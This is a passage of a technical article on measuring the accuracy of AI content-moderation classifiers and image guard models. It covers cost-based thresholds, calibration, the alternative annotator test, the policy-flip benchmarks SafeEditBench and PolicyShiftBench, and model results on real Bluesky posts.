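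Suppose raising the example classifier's threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 1%. The table gives the results for the 100,000 posts with 2.7% prevalence. Each wrongful removal has a weight of 1, and the weight of a missed violation varies.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Remove nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | 270 | 810 | 2,700 |
| Wrongful removals | 4,865 | 973 | 0 |
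| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | 5,135 | 1,783 | 2,700 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 | 6,215 | 5,023 | 13,500 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 10,265 | 17,173 | 54,000 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.845 | 0.500 |

If a miss and a wrongful removal are equally bad, the lower threshold is worse than no moderation at all. It becomes the better of the two thresholds once a miss is about seven times as bad as a wrongful removal. The higher threshold scores better on F1 and the lower one on balanced accuracy, regardless of how bad each mistake is, so a platform can't use either measure to choose a threshold.

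The harm from a mistake also varies by rule. A missed threat can lead to violence, while a missed swear word usually does little damage, so a single threshold for a whole policy rarely makes sense. Bluesky, for example, requires a Hive score of 0.96 for self-harm but only 0.90 for sexual activity. Majumdar and colleagues describe these fixed thresholds as potentially arbitrary and point out that a clear violation can score just below the threshold.

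If the scores are calibrated, the platform can calculate the threshold directly. Removing a post with probability p of violating the policy risks a cost of (1 − p) × C_removal, and leaving it up risks p × C_miss. Removal is cheaper when

p > C_removal / (C_removal + C_miss)

If a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. If a wrongful removal is five times as bad as a miss, it is 5/6.

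Scores calibrated on a balanced set won't be calibrated on ordinary traffic. When only the prevalence changes, researchers can correct a score by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 at 50% prevalence. At 2.7%, the odds become 4 × (0.027 / 0.973) = 0.11, which is a probability of 10%. A platform that still read 0.8 as an 80% chance of a violation, and removed posts with that score, would remove nine allowed posts for every violation.

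To check calibration, researchers group posts by score and compare each group's average score with its share of violations. They need to look at the high-scoring groups separately. In ordinary traffic, nearly all posts score near zero, so the average error over all posts can be tiny even if scores near the threshold are badly wrong. Researchers should choose both the threshold and the prompt wording using posts that are not in the final test.

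### Sending uncertain posts to people

A platform can use the classifier to remove posts with very high scores and pass those with low scores, and send the rest to moderators. The same calculation can set both thresholds. Suppose that a miss carries a loss of 5, a wrongful removal 1 and a human review 0.25, and that reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that a post violates the policy, review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when 5p > 0.25, and a lower expected loss than removing it when 1 − p > 0.25. The platform should therefore pass posts with a probability below 5%, remove those above 75% and send those in between to moderators. If reviewers make mistakes, review is less useful and the middle range narrows.

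Referral makes a classifier's score easy to inflate because the referred posts are the hard ones. Suppose the system removes 1,500 of the 100,000 posts, including 1,400 violations. It refers 3,000 to moderators, including 1,000 violations, and passes the remaining 95,500, including 300 violations. The moderators decide correctly on 90% of the violating posts they review and 90% of the allowed ones.

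| How the referred posts count | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 93% | 82% |
| All decided correctly | 96% | 89% |
| With the moderators' actual decisions | 88% | 85% |

Only the last row describes what users would experience. The first row is useful for checking the automatic decisions, provided researchers also report that 3% of posts, including 37% of all violations, went to people. The second row assumes that the moderators are always right. To compare two systems fairly, researchers should give them the same referral rate, because a system that sends more posts to people will usually make fewer mistakes on the posts it decides itself.

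### Comparing the model with a second human

Readers also need to know how often a second moderator matches the reference label before they can tell from any of these scores whether a model does the job as well as a moderator would. A model that matches the label on 86% of posts is close to human performance if the second moderator matches it on 88%, but if the moderator matches it on 97%, the model disagrees with the reference almost five times as often as the moderator does.

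F1 can measure agreement between two annotators because swapping them only swaps precision and recall, which leaves F1 unchanged. In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample, the final labels include 27 violations, and the two annotators first disagreed on 31 posts. If the final labels kept every verdict on which the annotators first agreed, they had agreed on at most 27 violations, so the F1 of one against the other was at most 54 / (54 + 31) = 0.64. Gemini 3.5 Flash's F1 of 0.60 against the final labels is much closer to that figure than to a perfect 1. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because discussion and a third annotator had made the final labels more consistent than one person's verdicts. For a fair comparison, someone who had no part in making the final labels would have to be scored against them.

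Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. They recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others. Suppose moderators A, B and C judge a post, and A says "allowed" while B, C and the model say "violating". When the test leaves out A, the model agrees with both B and C while A agrees with neither, so the model wins. When it leaves out B, the model and B each agree with C but not with A, and the tie counts as a win for both.

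For each annotator, the test then compares two shares. ρ_model is the share of posts on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_human is the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The model beats the annotator if the data show, with a correction for making several comparisons, that

ρ_model > ρ_human − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. A model passes if, with this allowance, it beats at least half of the annotators, so it can pass while doing somewhat worse than all of them. At least one of six models from 2024 passed on nine of the study's ten datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders,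 so an overall pass can hide a failure on a particular kind of judgment.

The basic test does not work when violations are rare. A program that never flags anything would tie with every moderator on nearly all posts, and its losses on the few violations would fall within ε. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always gives a very common label would pass, and they propose weighting each post by the inverse of its label's frequency. At 2.7% prevalence, a violation would count about 36 times as much as an allowed post. By their formula for effective sample size, 1,000 random posts would then be equivalent to only about 105 equally weighted ones, and 100 random posts to only about 10. A moderation test therefore needs either far more than 100 random posts or a sample enriched with violations.

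They also describe a version for cases with one trusted expert, which compares how closely the model and an ordinary annotator match the expert's labels. This suits a platform well because a member of the policy team can label the posts, and the test can then show whether the model or a frontline moderator is closer to that person's reading of the policy.

The original test requires all moderators to review the same posts, which they rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, although each post still needs at least three human labels. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per post, replaces one with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, a model passes if the data show that disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, rises by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, it must be reliably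 above 0.56 with the model's labels included.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. None passed on a hate speech dataset or on expert ratings of image captions. One image dataset has independent correct answers, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

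A pass still has to be interpreted alongside the level of human agreement. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. A model can also pass if it agrees with the larger of two groups of annotators but not the smaller one. The test can't detect mistakes that the model and the moderators share.

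### What a report of human-model agreement should state

At a minimum, readers need:

- the policy text, the model version and the prompt, and who made the reference labels and how
- how the researchers chose the posts, and the prevalence in each part of the test
- the four counts of right and wrong verdicts for each part, from which readers can calculate every measure here except the precision-recall area
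- confidence intervals, with the number of violations behind each recall figure
- the threshold, the posts used to choose it and the assumed costs of each mistake
- the number of refused and referred posts, and how they entered the score
- a second human's score on the same posts, against the same reference and by the same measure
- the precision expected at the platform's own prevalence, if the test has a different one

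## Testing whether the verdict changes when the policy changes

A classifier that doesn't use the policy it is given can still have a near-perfect F1 if researchers judge every post in the test by the same policy, because the correct verdict then depends only on the image. The model may have learned to predict those verdicts in training, or its default standard of harm may happen to match the policy. Either way, it will score as well as a model that uses the policy.

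Policy flips can distinguish models that apply the policy from models that ignore it. Each flip pairs the same image with two policies that require opposite verdicts. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right. Its accuracy over a set of flips is therefore 50%, however well it recognises harm.

### LlavaGuard's exception score

Helff and colleagues measured this ability with their exception samples, which are images that violate the default policy, shown with a policy that exempts the violated category. The Policy Exception Rate (PER) is the share of these samples that a model gets right:

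PER = correct verdicts on exception samples / all exception samples

The Policy Exception Score (PES) is the harmonic mean of that rate and balanced accuracy:

PES = 2 × PER × balanced accuracy / (PER + balanced accuracy)

The score is flawed because the correct verdict on every exception sample is "allowed". A program that allows everything has an exception rate of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, so its score is 2 × 100 × 50 / 150 = 66.7.

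Llama Guard 3 Vision behaved almost exactly like that program. It found 0.56% of the violations and scored 66.9. The exception rates in the table below are calculated from the other two measures.

| Model | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Exception score | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that allows everything | 0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.6 | 50.3 | 66.9 | 100 |
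| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, untuned | 4.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 | 99 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untuned | 29.2 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 72 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 45.2 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 72.9 | 77.3 | 82 |
| ImageGuard | 83.3 | 71.0 | 27.0 | 17 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 89 |

The smaller LLaVA-OneVision model missed 96% of violations and still outscored OpenAI's moderation model, which found nearly half of them. A high rate of allowed exceptions therefore means little unless recall is also high. A low rate is more informative. ImageGuard, another image guard model, found 83% of violations but allowed only about 17% of the exceptions, as a model that ignored them would.

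LlavaGuard-7B could not have reached 91% recall and an 89% exception rate by always giving the same answer. If both figures come from the same images, it flagged at least 80% of them and then correctly allowed them when the policy exempted their category (91 + 89 − 100 = 80). That is good evidence that it responds to exemptions. But the test exceptions, like those in its training data, all exempt whole categories, so the exception rate doesn't show whether it can apply a narrower exception.

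### SafeEditBench

Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench, a test that varies both the image and the policy. They took violating images from LlavaGuard's test set and used Nano Banana, Google's image editor, to change only the part that broke the rules, in one case replacing a weapon with a camera. Annotators then labelled the images under five policies, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the most restrictive. The pairs of original and edited images test whether a model notices a small but decisive detail, and the five policies test whether it can apply different rules to the same picture.

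Google's Gemini wrote the policies, which Piao and colleagues print in full. L1 bans targeted harassment, incitement against specific people and fraudulent impersonation. None of the test images breaks those rules, so the correct verdict under L1 is always "allowed". L2 adds rules against extremist propaganda and gratuitous gore. L3 resembles an ordinary platform's policy and bans nudity except in breastfeeding and medical images. L4 bans mockery of social groups and displays of extreme wealth. L5 is the policy of an imaginary theocracy. It bans nude statues, gambling and ballot boxes, and 59% of the images violate it.

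The scores below are F1 percentages, except under L1, where there are no violations to find and the score is accuracy.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4V-9B, a general-purpose VLM | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
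| QwenGuard-3B | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 22.4 | 0 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning on edited pairs | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on L1 only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the always-"safe" model from the section on fine-tuning. Llama Guard did nearly the same, except under L4.

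GLM-4V-9B seems to have made the opposite mistake. It flagged every image under L1, and its other scores also fit a model that flags nearly everything. A model that flags every image has perfect recall and precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). At L5's prevalence of 59%, its F1 would be 74%. No model in the table scores that high under L5, so an F1 of 70% there is not evidence that a model followed the theocracy's rules.

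Qwen2.5-VL and LlavaGuard-7B scored about twice as high under L5 as under L3, and GLM-4V scored more than two and a half times as high. These results don't fit Piao and colleagues' claim that models do well under the conventional policies, L3 and L4, and much worse under the extreme ones. F1 tends to rise with prevalence, which probably explains much of the difference between the L3 and L5 scores. Comparing models under one policy is therefore safer than comparing scores across policies. The paper's overall score isn't the plain mean of the five columns.

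Small differences between models also mean little because the test is small. The paper gives its size as 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another, and the L1 scores fit 118 images. At that size, each image changes the L1 score by almost a percentage point. Reinforcement learning on edited pairs raised the L1 score by about seven points, or eight images, compared with the untuned Qwen2.5-VL. It made little difference under L2 and L4 and lowered the scores under L3 and L5.

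The editing may also have given models a shortcut to the right verdict. Nano Banana would not produce harmful pictures, so the researchers could only turn violating images into harmless ones. A model that recognises AI editing could use it as a clue that an image is allowed under the more conventional policies. SafeEditBench also scores each policy separately, so it doesn't show how often a model judged the same image correctly under two policies that require different verdicts.

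### PolicyShiftBench and the Policy Shift Score

Song and colleagues directly score whether a model's verdict changes when the policy changes. Their test, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 questions about 265 images and uses 28 policies in seven risk categories. Each image appears with seven or eight prompts on average, and for all but three images the correct verdict is "violating" under some prompts and "allowed" under others. Three VLMs voted on the facts about each image, and logical rules turned those facts into reference labels.

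Half of the questions use 16 policies that also appear in PolicyShiftGuard's training data, though with different images. The other half use 12 held-out policies. In each half, 500 questions have the answer "violating" and 500 have the answer "allowed".

To calculate the Policy Shift Score (PSS), Song and colleagues group the questions that concern the same image and the same risk category. Within each group g, they form every possible pair of questions with opposite reference labels. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both questions right:

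s_g = correct pairs in group g / all pairs in group g

PSS = average of s_g over all groups that contain at least one pair

Averaging over groups prevents images with many policies from dominating the result.

Four of the familiar policies apply to a Renaissance painting of a nude with visible genitals but nothing sexually suggestive. The policies for general social media and for creative communities exempt art, while those for a family site and a lingerie shop don't. The table compares two invented models.

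| Policy | Correct verdict | Model that misses one rule | Model that flags all nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General social media | allowed | allowed | violating |
| Creative community | allowed | allowed | violating |
| Family site | violating | violating | violating |
| Lingerie shop | violating | allowed | violating |

Pairing each of the two permissive policies with each of the two restrictive ones gives four pairs. The model that misses one rule answers three of the four questions correctly. It gets both pairs with the family site right and both pairs with the lingerie shop wrong, so s_g = 2/4 = 50%. The model that flags all nudity has an F1 of 67% on these questions, but it gets no pair right, so its s_g is 0.

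A model that always gives the same answer has a Policy Shift Score of 0. A model that flags at random with probability p on each question scores p(1 − p), the chance that it gets both sides right. This score is highest when p = ½, where it reaches 25%.

### What the flips reveal

The table shows average F1 over both halves of PolicyShiftBench, followed by Policy Shift Scores.

| Model | F1, average | PSS, familiar policies | PSS, held-out policies | PSS, average |
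|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untuned | 61.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 51.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untuned | 49.4 | 32.1 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 45.4 | 55.9 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 66.7 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 64.8 |
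| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

The small Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on F1, but GPT-5.4 leads by 45.5 to 2.4 on Policy Shift Score. The Qwen model's accuracy on familiar policies was 50.0% and its F1 was 65.9%, almost the same as the 50% and 66.7% that a program would get by flagging everything.

A score below 25 usually means that a model repeats its verdict when the policy changes. A model can get both sides of a pair right, both wrong, or one of each, and the last outcome means that it gave the same verdict twice. The share of repeated verdicts is therefore

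2 × (accuracy − share of pairs with both sides right)

On familiar policies, this gives about 100% for Llama Guard 4, 71% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, just under 50% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 25% for PolicyShiftGuard-7B. These figures are rough because accuracy weights every question equally, while the Policy Shift Score weights every group equally.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini did worse on the familiar policies than on the held-out ones. The first group was familiar only to PolicyShiftGuard, so it gave neither general model an advantage. The familiar half also has more questions about nudity, 386 out of 1,000, compared with 66 in the held-out half. GPT-5.4 got 51% of the 386 right and Gemini 56%, compared with 93% for PolicyShiftGuard-7B. The 66 held-out questions all fall under a policy for medical and educational sites, and GPT-5.4 got 94% of them right.

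Song and colleagues also had people answer the questions without seeing the labels, and they were 88% accurate on familiar policies and 90% accurate on held-out ones. The paper gives no Policy Shift Score for people, but if their mistakes were independent, they would get both sides of a pair right about 77% of the time on familiar policies and 81% on held-out ones. By that estimate, PolicyShiftGuard-7B is close to human performance on familiar policies and about 10 points below it on held-out ones.

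Each model's scores changed very little between runs, but every run used the same 265 images. A different selection of images could move a score near 50 by up to about six points either way, so the choice of images could account for Gemini's five-point lead over GPT-5.4. The models' makers have since released newer versions, which may do better.

### How new the held-out policies are

PolicyShiftGuard's scores on familiar policies show that it can apply those policies to new images. The held-out half is a better test of whether it can follow a new policy, but those policies aren't entirely new to it, because some of the 14 additional policies used in its second stage of training closely resemble them. For example, one additional policy, for an anti-addiction site, prohibits hard drugs, cannabis and any act of consuming a substance. The held-out policy for an online pharmacy prohibits the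 same things except cannabis, so the model only has to stop flagging cannabis to follow it.

Many real revisions are just as small, so this ability is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can follow a policy with a different structure. For example, the held-out privacy policy is for a page where bank customers upload identity documents, and it prohibits every image that does *not* contain an identity document or a bank card. The privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard's training prohibit images that do contain such documents.

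| Accuracy on privacy questions (%) | Familiar policies | Held-out policy |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 90.6 | 15.3 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 93.5 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.7 | 92.0 |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B fell from 91% to 15% when the rule was reversed, probably because it kept treating images without identity documents as harmless. Gemini followed the reversed rule well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as badly as PolicyShiftGuard-7B despite having no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning isn't the only possible cause.

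The Policy Shift Score barely reflects this failure. The held-out half has only one privacy policy, so no image there can be paired with two privacy policies that give different verdicts on it. The same is true of nudity and of text in images. Under the published formula, these three categories should contribute few or no pairs to the held-out score, so PolicyShiftGuard-7B's 70.4 must come mostly from the other four categories.

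This also helps explain why PolicyShiftGuard-7B has a higher Policy Shift Score than Gemini on held-out policies but lower F1 and accuracy. Its accuracy is 69.9%, compared with Gemini's 78.3%. Without the 150 privacy questions, it would be about 80%, compared with 76% for Gemini. A platform that accepts only a specific kind of image should therefore test a fine-tuned guard on that rule before relying on it.

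A training method can also raise one measure while lowering the other. Shuffling the policies in the first stage of training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 but lowered its Policy Shift Score on held-out policies by 9.7 points, to 57.5. Training on matched pairs in the second stage then raised the score to 70.4.

### Machine-made labels and unusual policies

PolicyShiftBench's labels depend on facts that three VLMs extracted from each image. The three almost always agreed, but they can all make the same mistake, and a wrong fact produces a wrong label under every policy that uses it. Song and colleagues' internal reviewers found 95% of the labels they checked to be reasonable, but they could see each label as they judged it, so they may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

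Some labels also settle questions that the policy's wording leaves open. The policy on drugs for mainstream social media prohibits cannabis and allows "substances in laboratory/educational settings", but doesn't state which takes priority. The logical rule behind the labels prohibits cannabis regardless of setting. A model that allows a picture of a cannabis plant in a museum's botany display is therefore marked wrong, even though its answer is consistent with a reasonable reading of the policy.

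Both benchmarks include unusual policies. Piao and colleagues made L1 and L5 counterintuitive to test whether models follow the policy in the prompt. Song and colleagues based theirs on realistic settings, but their policy for global advertising prohibits pork, beef, alcohol and tattoos. Strange rules are useful because a model can't rely on common sense to get the answer, so a correct verdict is better evidence that it used the policy. But few platforms would adopt rules like L5's, and a model that fails on them may still apply ordinary rules well.

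In other ways, PolicyShiftBench is easier than real moderation. Its policies are short lists of visible things, with few terms that call for judgment, and they are all in English. Meta's policy is far longer and often depends on intent. A model that can't follow the short lists is unlikely to follow a policy like Meta's, but a good score is weaker evidence that a model can follow such a policy.

### Whether reasoning first helps

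Reasoning before answering helped the untuned models that Song and colleagues tested with and without it. It raised the average Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-35B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, from 18.6 to 29.8, and that of the 4-billion-parameter version from 4.4 to 17.8. The smaller model's F1 fell from 47.4% to 31.6% even as its accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, so F1 alone would have suggested that reasoning hurt it. Reasoning also increased the time per image from 0.12 seconds to about 13 for the larger model, and from 0.09 seconds to 20 for the smaller one.

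The fine-tuned models did worse with reasoning. The clearest comparison comes after the first stage of training, when Song and colleagues trained two versions of each model on the same examples, one with a written rationale before the answer and one without.

| PSS after the first stage | Familiar policies | Held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, answer only | 76.2 | 52.2 |
| 3B, rationale first | 51.0 | 41.9 |
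| 7B, answer only | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| 7B, rationale first | 60.3 | 41.4 |

The rationales may be the cause. A language model wrote each one in three short sentences after Song and colleagues had given it the correct answer. Training on such text may teach a model to justify a verdict instead of working one out. These results are therefore evidence against teaching a guard to reason with such rationales, but only weak evidence against reasoning in guards generally.

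*SingGuard* reports better results with reasoning on its own test of changing rules. Each of the test's 2,000 examples includes a new rule that either applies to the content or is a distraction. The new rule changes the correct verdict in some examples, from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and leaves it the same in others. SingGuard's slow mode, which checks the policy rule by rule, was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, an untuned general-purpose model.

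Those two figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because SingGuard was also trained extensively on edited rules. Accuracy is also easier to score well on here than the Policy Shift Score. If the four kinds of example were equally common, a model that knew the original label and ignored the new rule would be right half the time. The examples where the verdict stays the same are still useful, because they expose a model that changes its answer whenever it sees an unfamiliar rule. Language models wrote and checked the rules, so the test has the same weakness as PolicyShiftBench, whose labels are machine-made.

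### Shieldstral's adaptability test

Mistral tested Shieldstral's adaptability only on text. *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3% for the model, compared with 94.1% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a larger OpenAI guard model that reasons before it answers. Neither figure is comparable with the scores on PolicyShiftBench.

The developers wrote 90 yes/no questions, one for each category in a new list of harms. For each category, a language model wrote one text that belongs in it and another that belongs in a closely related category. For example, the correct answer to the question about physical violence is "yes" for a text that describes deliberate physical harm and "no" for one that describes a kidnapping.

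This test reverses a policy flip by keeping the question the same and changing the content. It shows whether a model can separate closely related kinds of harm using definitions it hasn't seen before, but not whether it would allow something harmful that a policy permits. It also gives the model one short question instead of the seven policies in each PolicyShiftBench prompt, and doesn't require it to recognise anything in a picture.

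An F1 of 91.3% is also closer to a trivial baseline than it looks. On the validation version of the test, Shieldstral's base model never answered "yes" and was 37.8% accurate, so "yes" must be correct for the other 62.2% of questions. A program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77% there. If the final test has a similar mix, the useful range of F1 is about 77% to 100%. On PolicyShiftBench, a program that always gives the same answer has a Policy Shift Score of zero.

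## Models against human labels and a deployed system on Bluesky

SafeEditBench and PolicyShiftBench test whether a model can follow invented policies. ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues released in September 2026, tests models on real Bluesky posts under the platform's own policy. It also includes the labels Bluesky had already given those posts, so researchers can compare a VLM with the system it might replace.

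### Four sets of posts

The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, about 1% of which had a label from Bluesky's moderation service. They then drew 1,000 posts for each of four sets:

- **Random posts** come in equal numbers from each month and keep the platform's ordinary mix of content.
- **Moderated posts** have one of nine Bluesky labels, such as "porn", "self-harm" or "rude", in roughly equal numbers.
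- **Near-moderated posts** have no Bluesky label but closely resemble posts that do. To find them, the researchers searched 40 million posts for the nearest unlabelled match to each moderated post.
- **Safe posts** come from 194 verified accounts of news organisations, universities, governments and similar bodies.

Two of the researchers first practised on 100 posts and wrote a codebook for hard cases, such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. They then labelled every post independently, and their overall agreement was a kappa of 0.813. They disagreed on 31 of the random posts, settling 21 by discussion and leaving ten to a third researcher, who also decided all the disagreements in the other sets. In the final labels, 2.7% of random posts, 83.7% of moderated posts, 34.6% of near-moderated posts and none of the safe posts violate the policy.

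### How Bluesky's own system works

According to Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview*, software catches harmful material at scale and trained people decide anything that needs context. Outsiders can check this because Bluesky publishes every label it applies. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) measured how long more than ten million labels took to appear. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". Software clearly applies most labels for sexual and graphic images, using the Hive scores and fixed thresholds described earlier. People apply "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", usually after someone has reported the post.

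Singh and colleagues also labelled 1,000 random posts, apparently the same ones as in ModerationBench, and found 27 violations. Ten were types that Bluesky's software handles, and it had caught six. The other 17 were types that Bluesky leaves mainly to human moderators, and none had a Bluesky label. Much of the system's low recall therefore comes from posts that moderators may never have seen.

The researchers rebuilt the software from Bluesky's published code and Hive's public service to find out why it misses images. Their copy flagged 311 of 336 images that Bluesky had labelled, so it was a good stand-in. They then ran it on 336 similar images that Bluesky had not labelled and found 36 violations that both Bluesky and the copy had missed. In 22 of these, a relevant Hive score fell below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, Hive had detected, with high confidence, something that Bluesky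 has no rule about, such as cleavage or a bare male chest. Bluesky may have left out some of those rules on purpose.

### Results with the full policy

The table shows how four general-purpose models performed on the random posts when Majumdar and colleagues gave them the whole policy. The counts are calculated from the published scores on the assumption that the set has 24 violations, the only total close to 27 that fits every recall figure.

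| Random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Violations found | Allowed posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 15 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 14 | 31 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

The models found similar numbers of violations, and most of the difference in F1 comes from false alarms. Gemini and Gemma 4 each found 16, but Gemma, an open-weight Google model that a platform can run on its own machines, flagged nine more allowed posts. With so few violations, the 95% interval for Gemini's recall runs from about 0.47 to 0.82, so the models' ranking could easily change in another sample.

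All four models have a much higher F1 than Bluesky's system, but they make a different kind of mistake. Nearly half the posts that Gemini flagged were allowed, while Bluesky's few labels were all correct. A platform might accept Gemini's error rate if it only puts a warning over flagged posts, but it would want a person to check them before removing any.

The other two sets with violations are less useful for comparing the models with Bluesky. The last row of the next table shows the results for a program that flags every post.

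| F1 | Moderated posts | Near-moderated posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's system | 0.91 | 0 |
| Program that flags everything | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Bluesky's system scores zero on the near-moderated posts, however good it is, because the researchers chose only posts without a Bluesky label. The moderated set has the opposite bias because every post in it has a Bluesky label, which guarantees the system perfect recall.

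The models' 0.92 on moderated posts is also weak evidence of skill, because flagging every post would score 0.91. Their precision and recall imply that they flagged about two thirds of the posts that Bluesky had labelled but the researchers considered allowed. The near-moderated scores are better evidence, since they are far above 0.51. None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts.

### Two flagging rates for the same system

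Bluesky's flagging rate on random posts is 0.6% in one of the study's tables and 0.3% in another. The human rate also appears as both 2.7% and 2.4%. The most likely explanation is that 12 of the 1,000 posts dropped out before scoring. Shieldstral's reported flagging rate of 34.21% on the random posts is impossible with exactly 1,000 posts, but that rate and the other models' rates in the same table all fit 988. Three flagged posts out of 988 is 0.3%, and 24 violations out of 988 is 2.4%.

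If so, the missing posts included three violations, all of which Bluesky had caught. Restoring them would raise Bluesky's recall from 3 in 24 to 6 in 27, the same figure that Singh and colleagues report, and its F1 from 0.22 to 0.36. Gemini's F1 would be between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on how many of the three it found and assuming it passed the other nine missing posts. Gemini would still be well ahead, but its F1 would be less than double Bluesky's, whereas Majumdar and colleagues describe it as nearly triple.

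### What the annotators and models could not see

The annotators were researchers, not professional moderators, and they judged each post without the conversation around it. The missing context matters most for insults, because 96% of the posts labelled "rude" in Bluesky's records are replies. When Singh and colleagues reviewed 1,000 labelled posts under the same conditions, they agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of original posts but only 71.5% of replies. They agreed on 51% of the posts labelled "rude", and often noted that they needed more context. A reply that looks harmless by itself may be part of a campaign of abuse. Bluesky may therefore have been right to label some of the posts that the annotators counted as over-flagged.

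Like the annotators, the models didn't see the threads. Their scores measure how well they match people with the same limited view, and could be quite different against moderators who can read the whole exchange. Neither the annotators nor the models opened linked pages, so a harmless-looking post that links to a harmful site counts as allowed.

The detailed rules in the prompt are also partly a substitute for Bluesky's own, which are unpublished. For the labels that Bluesky automates, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote the rules from Hive's documentation, which describes what Hive's classifier detects, not necessarily what Bluesky wants to label. The rule for "sexual" covers women in sports bras with nothing over them, so a model that applied it literally would flag a photograph of a woman running in one.

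The annotators worked from Bluesky's short official definitions and their own codebook, but the models never received the codebook. This difference may explain some of the models' false alarms.

### More policy detail, fewer false alarms

Majumdar and colleagues tested four prompts to measure how much each part of the policy helps. The first had only the label definitions (242 words). The second added the rationale, the third added the detailed rules, and the fourth had everything.

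Models flagged the most posts when given only the definitions. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved flagging rates on random posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the rationale had a smaller and less consistent effect, and some models flagged slightly more with the full policy than with definitions and rules alone. None of these changes made much difference on moderated posts.

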